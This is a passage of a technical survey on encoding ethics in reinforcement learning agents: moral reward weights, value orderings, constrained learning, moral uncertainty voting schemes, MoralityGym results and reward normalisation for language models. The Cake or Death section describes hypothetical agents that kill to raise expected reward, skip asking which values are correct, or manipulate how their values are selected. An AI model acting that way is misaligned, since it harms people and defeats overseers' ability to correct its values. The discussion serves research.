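The numerator is what the rival gains on the task and the denominator is what it loses morally. The weight has to exceed this ratio for every rival. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, only finitely many policies pick one fixed action in each state, so one of them has the largest ratio and any weight above it will do. (Policies that choose at random can't do better than the best of these.)

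Suppose a drone earns 46 points by flying low over a playground and 40 by going round. Children are outside half the time, and flying over them breaks a norm. The low route gains 6 points but loses an average of 0.5 on the moral reward, so the weight on the moral reward must exceed $6/0.5 = 12$ for going round to score higher. At exactly 12, both routes score 40.

A third route cuts across one corner of the playground. It earns 41 points, and a child is underneath one time in a hundred. It gains only 1 point but loses only 0.01 on the moral reward, so the weight must exceed 100. The less dangerous shortcut therefore determines the minimum weight, which is eight times what the more dangerous one requires.

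This applies the break-even rule for penalties to every policy at once, so it still depends on the designer's estimates of the risks. If the designer overestimates the risk at the corner, the weight will be too low and the drone will cut across.

### The civility game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues try the method on a small grid. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which hurts another pedestrian if it lands where they are standing, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The agent gets 20 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each earlier step. The moral reward is −1 for hitting the pedestrian and +1 for using the bin. The pedestrian has a 50 per cent chance of standing still at the start, so the agent can't be sure where they will be.

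The algorithm first finds the *convex hull*, which is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of positive weights. Here there are three:

| Policy | Task return | Moral return | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

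The returns are small because of discounting. With the discount factor of 0.7 used in training, a point earned four steps later is worth 0.24.

The algorithm then compares the Ethical policy with the Regimented policy, which has the next-highest moral return. The Regimented policy earns $1.43 - 0.59 = 0.84$ more on the task and $0.24 - 0.12 = 0.12$ less morally, so the Ethical policy scores higher overall only if the moral weight exceeds $0.84/0.12 = 7$. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose 7.1. A Q-learning agent trained with that weight settles on the Ethical policy within 1,500 episodes.

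The weight of 7 has no moral meaning, because it depends on how the designer scored the task. If the task had been scored at 40 points for arriving and −2 per step, the weight would have been 14. It also leaves little margin. At 7.1, the Ethical policy scores about 2.29 and the Regimented policy about 2.28, so an agent that learned slightly imprecisely could easily end up with the wrong one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the smallest weight that works, so that the new environment stays close to the original, but a designer worried about imperfect training would choose a larger one.

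The policy that sets the weight doesn't break any norm, either. A weight just above 5.2 already stops the agent from throwing rubbish at people. Raising it from there to 7 makes the agent use the bin even when throwing the rubbish aside would hurt nobody, although Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues classify throwing it aside in that case as permitted. Their definition of ethical behaviour thus turns praiseworthy acts into requirements that outrank the job. They admit that the definition looks too restrictive but defend it as necessary for the guarantee. This hardly matters in a game with one piece of rubbish, but a medicine drone that could always find another lost hiker to help would never deliver the medicine.

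The guarantee also assumes that a fully moral policy exists. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues justify this with the principle that "ought implies can", but their condition is stronger than being able to avoid breaking norms. The agent must be able to do the greatest possible amount of good without breaking any. Suppose the drone can reach an injured hiker only by entering forbidden airspace. Helping scores +1 and trespassing scores −1, so doing both scores zero, and if one trespass lets the drone help two hikers, the total is positive. No choice of $w$ changes this, because $w$ multiplies both scores.

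*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) avoids this problem by using a single moral reward that covers only compliance with norms. It proves the same kind of result, that if a compliant policy exists, some finite weight makes every best policy compliant.

### Several values in order

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to a ranked list of values, each with its own reward. It proves that in any finite environment, some set of weights makes the policy that maximizes the weighted sum of rewards lexicographically best. The proof starts with the two lowest-ranked values, which need only one weight by the argument above. Once they are combined into one reward, adding the next value up is another two-objective problem, and the same step repeats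 to the top of the ranking.

They illustrate the ordering with a single choice among four actions. In the table below, the values run from most to least important.

| Action | Scores on the three values | Total with weights 100, 10, 1 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 3 | 843 | 15 |
| B | 8, 1, −2 | 808 | 7 |
| C | 2, 5, 3 | 253 | 10 |
| D | −1, 5, 4 | −46 | 8 |

The lexicographic order is A, B, C, D, and the weights 100, 10 and 1 reproduce it. Equal weights also put A first, which is all the guarantee requires, but they put B last. An agent that failed to learn A would then favor C, although B does far better on the most important value. The algorithm looks for the smallest weights that put the right policy first, so it may rank the other policies in the wrong order.

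The main experiment uses a simulated car that should avoid pedestrians (safety), avoid bumpy ground (comfort) and reach its destination (achievement), in that order of priority. The achievement reward is 14 for arriving and −1 for every other step. Hitting a pedestrian gives −10 on the safety reward, and hitting a bump gives −10 on the comfort reward. Fourteen policies are each best for some set of positive weights on these rewards. The moral policy hits nobody, avoids every bump and has an achievement return of 6. A policy that maximises achievement alone gets 10, so the moral policy's achievement return is 40 per cent lower.

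The computed weights are 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, in the order in which the paper lists the rewards. With these weights, driving over a bump loses 7.5 points and hitting a pedestrian loses 5.5. The paper swaps comfort and safety in a few places, so this order may be a mistake, but even with the two weights reversed, driving over two bumps would lose more points than hitting a pedestrian. The weights work because one route avoids both harms. On a road where the car had to choose between them, these weights could make it hit the pedestrian to avoid a bump, and the designer would have to run the algorithm again.

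Running the algorithm can take a long time. The team tested it on artificial grids with between two and nine values. Half of the 64 set-ups took at most 10 seconds, and 13 took more than 10 hours. With seven positions along each dimension of the grid, the average times were:

| Values | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
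| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each extra value adds a dimension to the grid and multiplies the number of states by seven, so part of the growth comes from the larger grid. But the time per state also rises more than eightfold between four values and seven. A real car's cameras can produce far more than a million different states.

The full version of this work, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. It again uses the car and the artificial grids, and reports that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order of its values.

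### When the order depends on the situation

Knoks and Slavkovik object that such an order never changes. In their example, rescuing the drowning child matters more than keeping the dinner promise, but in other situations a promise may matter more than a child's welfare.

A strict ranking makes the problem worse. If welfare always ranks above promises, a robot will rightly break a promise to save a child drowning in a pond, but it will also wrongly break any promise to make a child very slightly happier, for example by buying them an ice cream.

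A designer can split the values more finely, so that preventing death ranks above promises and giving small pleasures ranks below them. This handles both cases, but it puts the moral judgement into the definitions of the values, and each new situation may require another split. Similarly, the designer could set a threshold, so that the robot protects the child's welfare up to an acceptable level and then turns to its promises, but the designer would have to choose that level.

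Changing the order between deployments is easier. The convex hull contains a best policy for every possible order, so a designer who reorders the values only has to repeat the last two steps of the algorithm, which took about a hundredth of a second even with seven values. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) proposes that designers refine the hierarchy before deployment by working through situations in which values conflict. That could produce one order for ambulances and another for taxis. Setting the order before deployment wouldn't by itself help a robot that encounters both the drowning child and the ice-cream van in the same deployment.

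A third option is to leave the values unranked. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025) compute all the Pareto-optimal protocols for a simulated fire-service emergency and let the service's decision-makers choose the one they prefer. The decision-makers can then compare actual ways of behaving without having to rank "proximity" against "professionalism" in the abstract.

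Knoks and Slavkovik also object to calling achievement a moral value. Achievement is the agent's own goal, and the method's only restriction is that it can't be ranked first. If the values are ranked safety, achievement, comfort, the car will drive over bumps to arrive sooner, which seems fine. But if the third value were honesty, the same ranking would train an agent to lie whenever lying helped it do its job.

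### Choosing a budget instead of a penalty

A designer can also set a limit on violations and leave the penalty to the training algorithm. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, the agent has a task reward and a separate cost, such as 1 for each broken norm. It has to solve

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected task return, $J_C$ the expected total cost and $d$ the budget. One common method turns this into a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

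$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the agent is just maximising its task reward with a penalty of $\lambda$ per violation. But $\lambda$ doesn't stay fixed. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the cost and updates the penalty:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The penalty rises when the agent is over budget and falls when it is under budget. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes.

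The playground drone, with its two original routes, can be given a budget of 0.1 violations per trip. The penalty starts at 0, so the drone flies low and commits 0.5 violations per trip on average. With $\eta = 10$, each round on the low route raises the penalty by $10 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 4$. Once the penalty passes 12, the drone flies around the playground and commits no violations, so the penalty falls by 1 per round. The penalty then fluctuates around 12, the figure the weight calculation gave, without anyone having to calculate it beforehand.

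The drone ends up taking the low route on 20 per cent of trips, which uses the budget exactly. The best policy under this constraint is to take the low route at random at that rate, for an average of 41.2 points. A budget can therefore reliably produce a chosen rate of violations, which no fixed penalty could do earlier. But a designer who thinks of 0.1 as a safety margin may be surprised that the drone uses all of it. The drone also goes over budget early in training, while the penalty is still rising, so the early rounds should take place in a simulator.

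The designer now has to choose the budget $d$ instead of the penalty $\lambda$. This is easier, because people can more easily say how many low flights over a school they would tolerate than how large $\lambda$ should be. The budget also keeps its meaning when the task reward or the environment changes, since the penalty adjusts during retraining. The budget is harder to interpret if the algorithm discounts costs. At a discount factor of 0.99, a violation a hundred steps away counts only 37 per cent as much against the budget as one now.

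With a budget of zero, the agent does its job as well as it can without breaking any norms. It has no reason to do anything praiseworthy, so in the civility game it would prefer the Regimented policy to the Ethical one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that constrained processes can't express their ordering of objectives. This limitation may be an advantage for a designer who thinks praiseworthy acts should stay optional.

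### Rules outside the reward

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein developed ethically compliant planning in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021). It applies constraints to agents that already know how their environment works. The system describes the task and the moral facts separately, and a moral principle determines which policies are acceptable. The planner then finds the acceptable policy with the highest task return. An engineer can change either the task reward or the ethics without changing the other.

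A version of the principle based on divine command theory lists forbidden states and requires the chance of entering them to be zero. A version based on virtue ethics allows only actions that match examples of good conduct. A version based on prima facie duties, which are duties that stronger ones can override, gives each neglected duty a penalty and keeps the expected total below a tolerance, so somebody still has to choose both the penalties and the tolerance.

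Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein call the task return that an agent gives up by being ethical the "price of morality", and they measured it for a simulated self-driving car. By this measure, Rodriguez-Soto's car gave up 40 per cent of its task return. Making the principles stricter can raise this figure but never lower it, because stricter principles leave fewer policies to choose from. It can help a company decide whether a job is worth automating, but a high figure doesn't show that the principle is too strict, since the shortest route may go through a playground.

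The reason-based architecture addresses the worry about context more directly. Its agent learns from feedback on particular cases which facts give rise to which obligations. For instance, the fact that someone has fallen into the water may be a reason to rescue them. The agent works out its obligations from the facts of its situation and pursues its task in ways that meet those obligations. It can then explain what it did by citing a reason rather than a reward total. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, but someone has to judge the cases, and the agent can respond only to facts that it can recognise.

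### Absolute prohibitions under risk

If the designer means "never" literally, even a tiny risk can make all these methods produce a useless result. Suppose a delivery earns 50 points and every flight has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, while a drone on the ground injures nobody. A lexicographic drone never takes off. The computed weight comes out at just over 50 million, which also keeps the drone on the ground, as does a budget of zero.

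The designer could add an obligation to deliver the medicine, so that staying on the ground breaks a norm as well. But in the scheme of Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, every broken norm scores −1, which makes one missed delivery as bad as one injury. The drone would then fly even if it had a 90 per cent chance of hurting somebody. Ranking the two norms doesn't solve the problem either, because the drone would stay on the ground if avoiding injury came first and would fly however great the danger if delivery came first.

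Philosophers face the same difficulty with moral theories that contain absolute prohibitions. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop it is to shoot the skier, who may be innocent. If killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden and any chance of innocence counts, shooting is never permissible, because nobody is ever completely certain that the skier is guilty.

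The natural fix is a probability threshold, such as a rule that shooting is permissible if the chance of innocence is below 5 per cent. Jackson and Smith object with a case of two skiers, each threatening a different group of ten people. If each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent, the rule permits each shot on its own. But the chance of killing at least one innocent person by firing both is $1 - 0.96^2 = 7.84$ per cent, which is over the threshold, so the rule forbids firing both.

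A drone company might limit the chance of injuring someone to one in a million per flight. If it makes a million flights a year at that limit, it has a 63 per cent chance of injuring at least one person in a year. The company could set the limit per year instead. Then a flight that was allowed in January might be forbidden in December because earlier flights had used up the year's permitted risk, even though the people below would be in no more danger. A designer who writes a constraint has to choose the period it covers as well as $d$, and no moral theory determines whether that period should be a flight, a year or the lifetime of the fleet.

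*Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends thresholds by applying them to each potential victim separately. Prohibitions on killing protect individuals, and neither skier faces a greater risk because the other exists. For the drones, this would mean limiting the risk to each resident. That is a sensible rule, and it prevents a company from sending every flight over the same poor neighbourhood. But it doesn't limit the total risk. A company could expose ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk each, expect ten injuries, and stay within the rule. Someone who finds that unacceptable cares about how many people are hurt as well as how well each person is protected, and needs a second limit.

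Somebody still has to choose the threshold, but it is at least a limit on risk, and people already argue about such limits for dams and medicines.

### MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 test environments for agents with ranked norms. Most are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. The agent moves around a grid and can pull levers and push people or animals. It gets 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 100 for being hit by the trolley.

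A *morality chain* is a ranked list of norms. One chain ranks minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. Another ranks avoiding direct personal harm to a human, such as pushing someone onto the track, above minimising the number of humans harmed, and repeats this pattern for animals and robots. Two other chains add a norm against letting the agent itself come to harm.

Each norm gives a policy a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and the others follow from the formula

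$$w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j + 1\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of norms and $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should count. With $\beta = 0.01$ and two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. With six norms, the top weight is about 21 billion.

In one scenario, the agent can do nothing and let five people die, pull a lever so that three die, or push one person onto the track so that only that person dies. The two possible rankings give these scores:

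| Action | Avoiding personal harm first | Minimising deaths first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 0.004 | 0.796 |

In the first column, pulling the lever saves two lives and raises the score by 0.002, so a reader who sees an average of 0.99 can't tell whether the agent pulled it. The weights also imply a rule about risk, because a 0.5 per cent chance of pushing someone lowers the score by as much as letting all five die instead of none. Dividing $\beta$ by ten would reduce that equivalent probability to about 0.05 per cent, so $\beta$ works as a threshold of the kind Jackson and Smith discuss, even though Rosen and colleagues introduce it as a matter of measurement.

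The tests compared a random agent with four trained ones. Three used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps), one with the task reward alone, one with a fixed penalty of 50 times the moral cost, and one with a Lagrangian penalty. The fourth used CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which is designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. The averages below weight all 14 published combinations of chain and scenario equally.

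| Method | Average | Classic trolley problem, fewest deaths first | Push, switch or self-sacrifice, avoiding personal harm first |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, fixed penalty | 0.91 | 0.935 | 0.996 |
| CPO | 0.74 | 0.890 | 0.849 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.297 | 0.955 |
| PPO, Lagrangian penalty | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.625 |
| PPO, task reward only | 0.23 | 0.037 | 0.192 |

The random agent scored 0.955 because an agent that moves at random seldom pushes anyone under a trolley, and not pushing accounts for nearly the whole score on that chain. Training on the task reward alone made agents worse than random in 12 of the 14 combinations, presumably because they learned to head straight for the goal and ignore the lever.

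The Lagrangian method did worse than random in 13 combinations, but this is probably weak evidence about constrained learning in general. Rosen and colleagues set the cost limit to 0 for both constrained methods. In a trolley problem somebody often gets hurt whatever the agent does, so in those scenarios no policy could meet the limit. The Lagrangian penalty should then have kept rising until it outweighed almost everything else in the agent's objective. Yet in four combinations the Lagrangian agent scored exactly the same as the agent trained only on the task, which suggests that the penalty hardly affected what it learned. The constrained agents also used a different software library and different settings from the other agents.

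The other two PPO agents can be compared more directly, since they used the same library and differed only in the penalty. Adding the hand-set penalty raised the average from 0.23 to 0.91, and that agent came first in all 14 combinations on a benchmark designed to test strict moral priorities.

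## How can rival moral theories share one reward scale?

MoralityGym scores an agent against one ranking of norms at a time, but a designer may not know which ranking is right, or even which moral theory is. The designer can hedge by giving each theory a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and training the agent on the average of the theories' rewards, weighted by credence.

### Cake or Death

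The Cake or Death dilemma, which Abel and colleagues formalised, shows how a shared reward scale can go wrong. In Stuart Armstrong's original blog post, *Cake, or death!*, each cake is worth 1 point under one hypothesis and each death is worth 1 point under the other. The agent can bake one cake or kill three people. If the hypotheses are equally likely and the agent can't ask which is right, it kills the three people because that has the higher expected reward.

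But the example gives no reason why a death on one hypothesis should matter as much as a cake on the other. If the designer had scored each death at 0.3, the second hypothesis would still favour killing, but the agent would bake, because the expected reward would be 0.45 for killing and 0.5 for baking.

If the agent can ask without losing reward, asking is best on any scale, because the agent then gets the top score on whichever hypothesis is true. Armstrong's first version of the agent didn't ask, because it valued its future actions by its present beliefs. It valued a cake it would be told to bake at 0.5 and three deaths it would be told to cause at 1.5. Asking was therefore worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 for killing straight away.

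A corrected agent can still go wrong if it predicts that the answer will be "cake" but updates its values only when it hears the answer. Asking is then worth 1 and staying ignorant is worth 1.5. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies the general problem of agents that manipulate how their values are selected. Abel and colleagues avoid this problem by making the correct reward function a hidden fact about the environment, so an agent that can predict the answer has already learned which function is correct.

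Knoks and Slavkovik object that the example makes killing the morally best act in one state. They also call the underlying moral theory "very odd", and compare it to an agent that doesn't know whether self-interest requires it to eat nutritious food or to kill itself. They allow that the example may be a joke. These objections mostly disappear with two theories that people actually hold, but the problem of scale gets worse because nobody has stipulated the numbers.

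### Why the theories don't supply a unit

The weighted average is

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i C_i W_i(s,a,s')$$

where $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $W_i$ is what philosophers call *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the theory's reasons for an option. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend maximising this sum when the theories share a scale. Often they don't. Even a theory that meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions fixes its numbers only up to a choice of unit and zero. Doubling them all leaves each of its verdicts unchanged, including its verdicts on gambles, but doubles its influence on the sum.

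A designer can match two theories' units in a case where they agree, but the resulting exchange rate depends on the case chosen. MacAskill and colleagues try this with utilitarianism and *prioritarianism*, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug gives two people of the same age nine more years each. The utilitarian values a life at its length, and the prioritarian at the square root of its length. Both theories agree that saving both people is twice as good as saving one. If the patients are 16, saving one is worth $25 - 16 = 9$ to the utilitarian and $\sqrt{25} - \sqrt{16} = 1$ to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If they are 64, saving one is worth $73 - 64 = 9$ and $\sqrt{73} - \sqrt{64} \approx 0.54$, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

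A poorly chosen common scale can leave a theory with almost no influence on decisions. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's happiness, while average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people. MacAskill and colleagues quote the philosopher Brian Hedden's example of a policy that raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness. If a unit of total happiness equals a unit of average happiness, the weighted sum favours the policy unless the agent is more than 99.99999999 per cent sure of the average view. If the two theories were instead scaled to match in a world of $10^{100}$ people, the average view would determine almost every real decision.

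### One theory, three scales

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, use a version of the trolley problem in which the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group, in this case ten people. Their version of utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while their version of deontology counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as worse than diverting.

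The table gives each theory a credence of one half and multiplies the deontological values by 0.1, 1 or 10.

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Average, × 0.1 | Average, × 1 | Average, × 10 | Variance-normalised, any scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 | **−0.70** | −2.50 | −20.50 | −0.27 |
| Divert | −2 | −1 | −1.05 | **−1.50** | −6.00 | **0.49** |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −5.00 | −5.00 | **−5.00** | −0.21 |

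All three versions of deontology agree about every choice and every gamble. But under simple weighting, the agent pushes the man if it uses the first version, diverts the trolley if it uses the second, and does nothing if it uses the third.

Variance normalisation removes the effect. For each theory, it subtracts the mean value of the options from each option's value and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. The deontological values have a mean of −1.67 and a standard deviation of 1.70. Multiplying every value by 10 also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by 10, so the normalised values stay the same.

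The philosopher Ted Lockhart had proposed a simpler rule: treat the best options as equally good under every theory, and the worst options as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort everything into two categories. Suppose Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. If Lockhart's rule covers all possible decisions, a single lie is as bad under the ban as that outcome is under utilitarianism. Even with only 1 per cent credence in the ban, Sophie then shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

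They argue that equalising variance gives each theory "equal say". A theory that assigns every option the same value has no influence on a decision. If we plot a theory's values as a point in space, with one axis per option, its distance from the nearest such theory is proportional to its standard deviation. Equalising the standard deviations therefore puts all theories equally far from having no influence.

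### Nash voting

MacAskill and colleagues mostly consider single decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman tried two methods for an agent that takes many small steps.

In *Nash voting*, a separate neural network represents each theory and learns to vote in a way that maximises that theory's total value. Each network gets the same budget of votes for the episode. In every state it casts a vote $V_i(s,a)$, positive or negative, on each action, and the agent takes the action

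$$\arg\max_a \sum_i C_i V_i(s,a)$$

The system then deducts $\sum_a |V_i(s,a)|$ from each network's budget. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own strategy.

The credences multiply the votes rather than the budgets, because scaling the budgets would make the result depend on how finely the theories are divided. Suppose votes have a quadratic cost, so that a budget of $b$ buys $\sqrt{b}$ votes. With 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in deontology, scaled budgets would buy 0.77 and 0.63 votes, and utilitarianism would win. If a philosopher then split deontology into two versions that agree about the case, with 20 per cent credence each, their budgets would together buy $2\sqrt{0.2} = 0.89$ votes, and deontology would win.

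Nash voting never compares the theories' units, but it can ignore the stakes and miss compromises. In the classic trolley problem, the agent can divert the trolley from $X$ people towards one. Both theories' networks use all their votes on this single decision, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether $X$ is 2 or 10. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing how many people the second would endanger, the networks learned to save votes on minor cases, and the stakes began to affect the outcome. With three options, the agent always pushed the man or did nothing, apart from minor artefacts. It didn't choose the compromise of diverting the trolley, because each network voted for its own favourite.

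### Variance voting

*Variance voting* prevents this tactical behaviour by calculating the votes directly from the theories' values. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total future value, according to theory $i$, of taking action $a$ and then following the agent's joint policy. With $k$ actions and a mean value of $\mu_i(s)$ across them, the spread is

$$\sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_a \big(Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)\big)^2\right]$$

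Theory $i$'s vote for each action is the distance of that action's value from the mean, divided by the square root of the spread:

$$v_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

The agent multiplies each theory's vote by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. A theory that always gives every available action the same value has a spread of zero, so Ecoffet and Lehman add a tiny constant to $\sigma_i^2$ to prevent division by zero.

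Ordinary Q-learning doesn't work here because it assumes that the agent will take theory $i$'s favourite action at the next step. In one test, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Q-learning gives lying a higher utilitarian value than not lying, because it assumes that the push will follow. Deontology then outvotes utilitarianism at the second step, so the agent has lied without saving anyone. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore update each $Q_i$ using the action the joint policy actually takes.

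Variance voting took account of the stakes in the classic problem and chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close. It can respond to the stakes because $\sigma_i^2$ is an average over all the states the agent meets, so a case with ten people on the track counts as high-stakes compared with the others in training.

This means that the range of training cases affects the moral verdict. Take a single choice between diverting and doing nothing, with equal credences. If training draws $X$ evenly between 1 and 10, as it did in the experiments, utilitarianism has a standard deviation of 2.6 and deontology 0.5. The agent diverts the trolley when

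$$\frac{X-1}{2.6} > \frac{1}{0.5}$$

which means when there are at least seven people on the track. If training drew $X$ between 1 and 100, the agent would divert only for 59 or more. An agent trained on bigger disasters would let ten people die in a case where the other would save them, even though both use the same theories and the same credences.

### Why an unused option can change the choice

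Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people. It has a value of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, so it is never the best option under either theory. But adding it made variance voting switch from diverting the trolley to doing nothing in many cases.

We can see why in a single decision with five people on the track and 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism. Without the doomsday action, each theory's normalised values are +1 for the option it prefers and −1 for the other. The theories prefer different options, so utilitarianism wins because it has the higher credence. Adding the doomsday action raises utilitarianism's standard deviation from 2 to 140, but deontology's only from 0.5 to 4.5. After normalisation, the difference between harming one person and harming five is only $4/140 = 0.03$ for utilitarianism, while the objection to diverting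 is $1/4.5 = 0.22$ for deontology. Utilitarianism would now need a credence of about 89 per cent to win.

Deleting options that every theory rejects would solve this case, but the designer would have to restore the doomsday action as soon as they gave even a small credence to a theory that favoured it.

Counting an option twice can also change how much influence each theory has. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories each have a variance of 54 across four options. Splitting one option into two identical ones changes the variances to 59 and 66, so the second theory loses influence. They suggest giving each option a size, so that the two halves together count as much as the original. To apply this to a robot, someone would have to decide the size of options such as "turn left".

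| | Simple weighting | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by rescaling one theory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to the stakes in a single decision | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can choose a compromise | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unaffected by an option no theory would choose | Yes | Yes | No |

Ecoffet and Lehman think the gaps may be unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no deterministic voting system can meet all three of these conditions: no single voter always decides, an option never beats one that every voter prefers, and adding an option never changes the choice between the existing ones. Variance voting meets the second condition but breaks the third. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting meets the third but breaks the second, though they have no proof. Simple weighting can meet all three, but only because the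 designer has fixed a common unit. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley draws on similar theorems in ethics to argue that a powerful AI system shouldn't have a utility function.

Choosing a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, isn't a good solution. If a theory with 0.1 per cent credence required pressing a doomsday button, an agent that drew a theory at every step would have a 63 per cent chance of pressing it within a thousand steps.

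Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments are small, with each variant trained once on simple grids. Nash voting often failed to settle, and for unstable runs they published the result that looked to them most like the equilibrium. Variance voting was steadier, but they constructed a case in which it can never settle, because each of two policies produces variances that favour switching to the other.

They also trained the agents across a wide range of credences, so a designer can change the credences later without retraining. The credences could come from the designer's beliefs or a survey, but it remains unclear who has the authority to choose them.

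### Worse by every theory's standard

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) raises a problem for agents whose credences change. Suppose an agent is evenly divided between two theories and expects news that will raise its credence in one of them to 60 per cent. After the news, the agent must choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and a risky option worth 5 on the theory it now favours and 1 on the other.

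With only two options, variance normalisation gives both theories the same spread, so the agent follows the more credible one and takes the risk. If the first theory is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the news will favour it, so this plan has an expected value of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4$. The same holds for the second theory. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4 whichever theory is true, so the agent's plan is worse in both cases.

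Averaging each theory's variance over both possible situations would fix this. The two theories would then have the same divisor, and a loss of 3 at 40 per cent credence would outweigh a gain of 1 at 60 per cent. But the agent's choice would depend on options it would have had if the news had been different, which Gustafsson considers implausible. A designer could reasonably accept this dependence to avoid a plan that every theory rates as worse.

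### Combining rewards since 2025

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) avoids a common scale by representing the situation differently for each theory, with numbers for utilitarianism and duties for deontology. Its planner compares actions by hypothetical retrospection, which means judging how a decision would look in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. The test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. This approach handles theories that don't come with numbers, but it is a planning method and doesn't produce a reward for training.

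Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, face the same scaling problem when they train on several rewards at once. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out two ways to combine the rewards. GRPO adds the raw rewards and then normalises the total. A variant called GDPO first normalises each reward $k$ separately, so that answer $i$ gets

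$$\sum_k w_k \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \text{mean}(r^{(k)})}{\text{std}(r^{(k)})}$$

and then rescales the result across the whole training batch. The first step is variance voting with answers in place of actions and chosen weights in place of credences.

Normalising each reward separately improves training when one reward would otherwise dominate the total. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports that a reward for correct formatting can dilute the reward for accuracy in this way, and uses separate normalisation to prevent it. *CorrGRPO* (2026) changes only the divisor, not the raw total, so multiplying one reward by 10 can still change which answer ranks first.

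Normalising can also exaggerate tiny differences. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes groups of answers whose rewards were nearly identical. Dividing by their tiny spread turned random noise into a full-sized signal, and training failed. Normalising over the whole batch fixed this. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) got better and more varied answers from a noisy learned reward by not dividing by the spread. A moral theory that barely distinguishes between the options in one situation could be amplified in the same way, which is a practical reason to average the variance over many situations, as Ecoffet and Lehman do.

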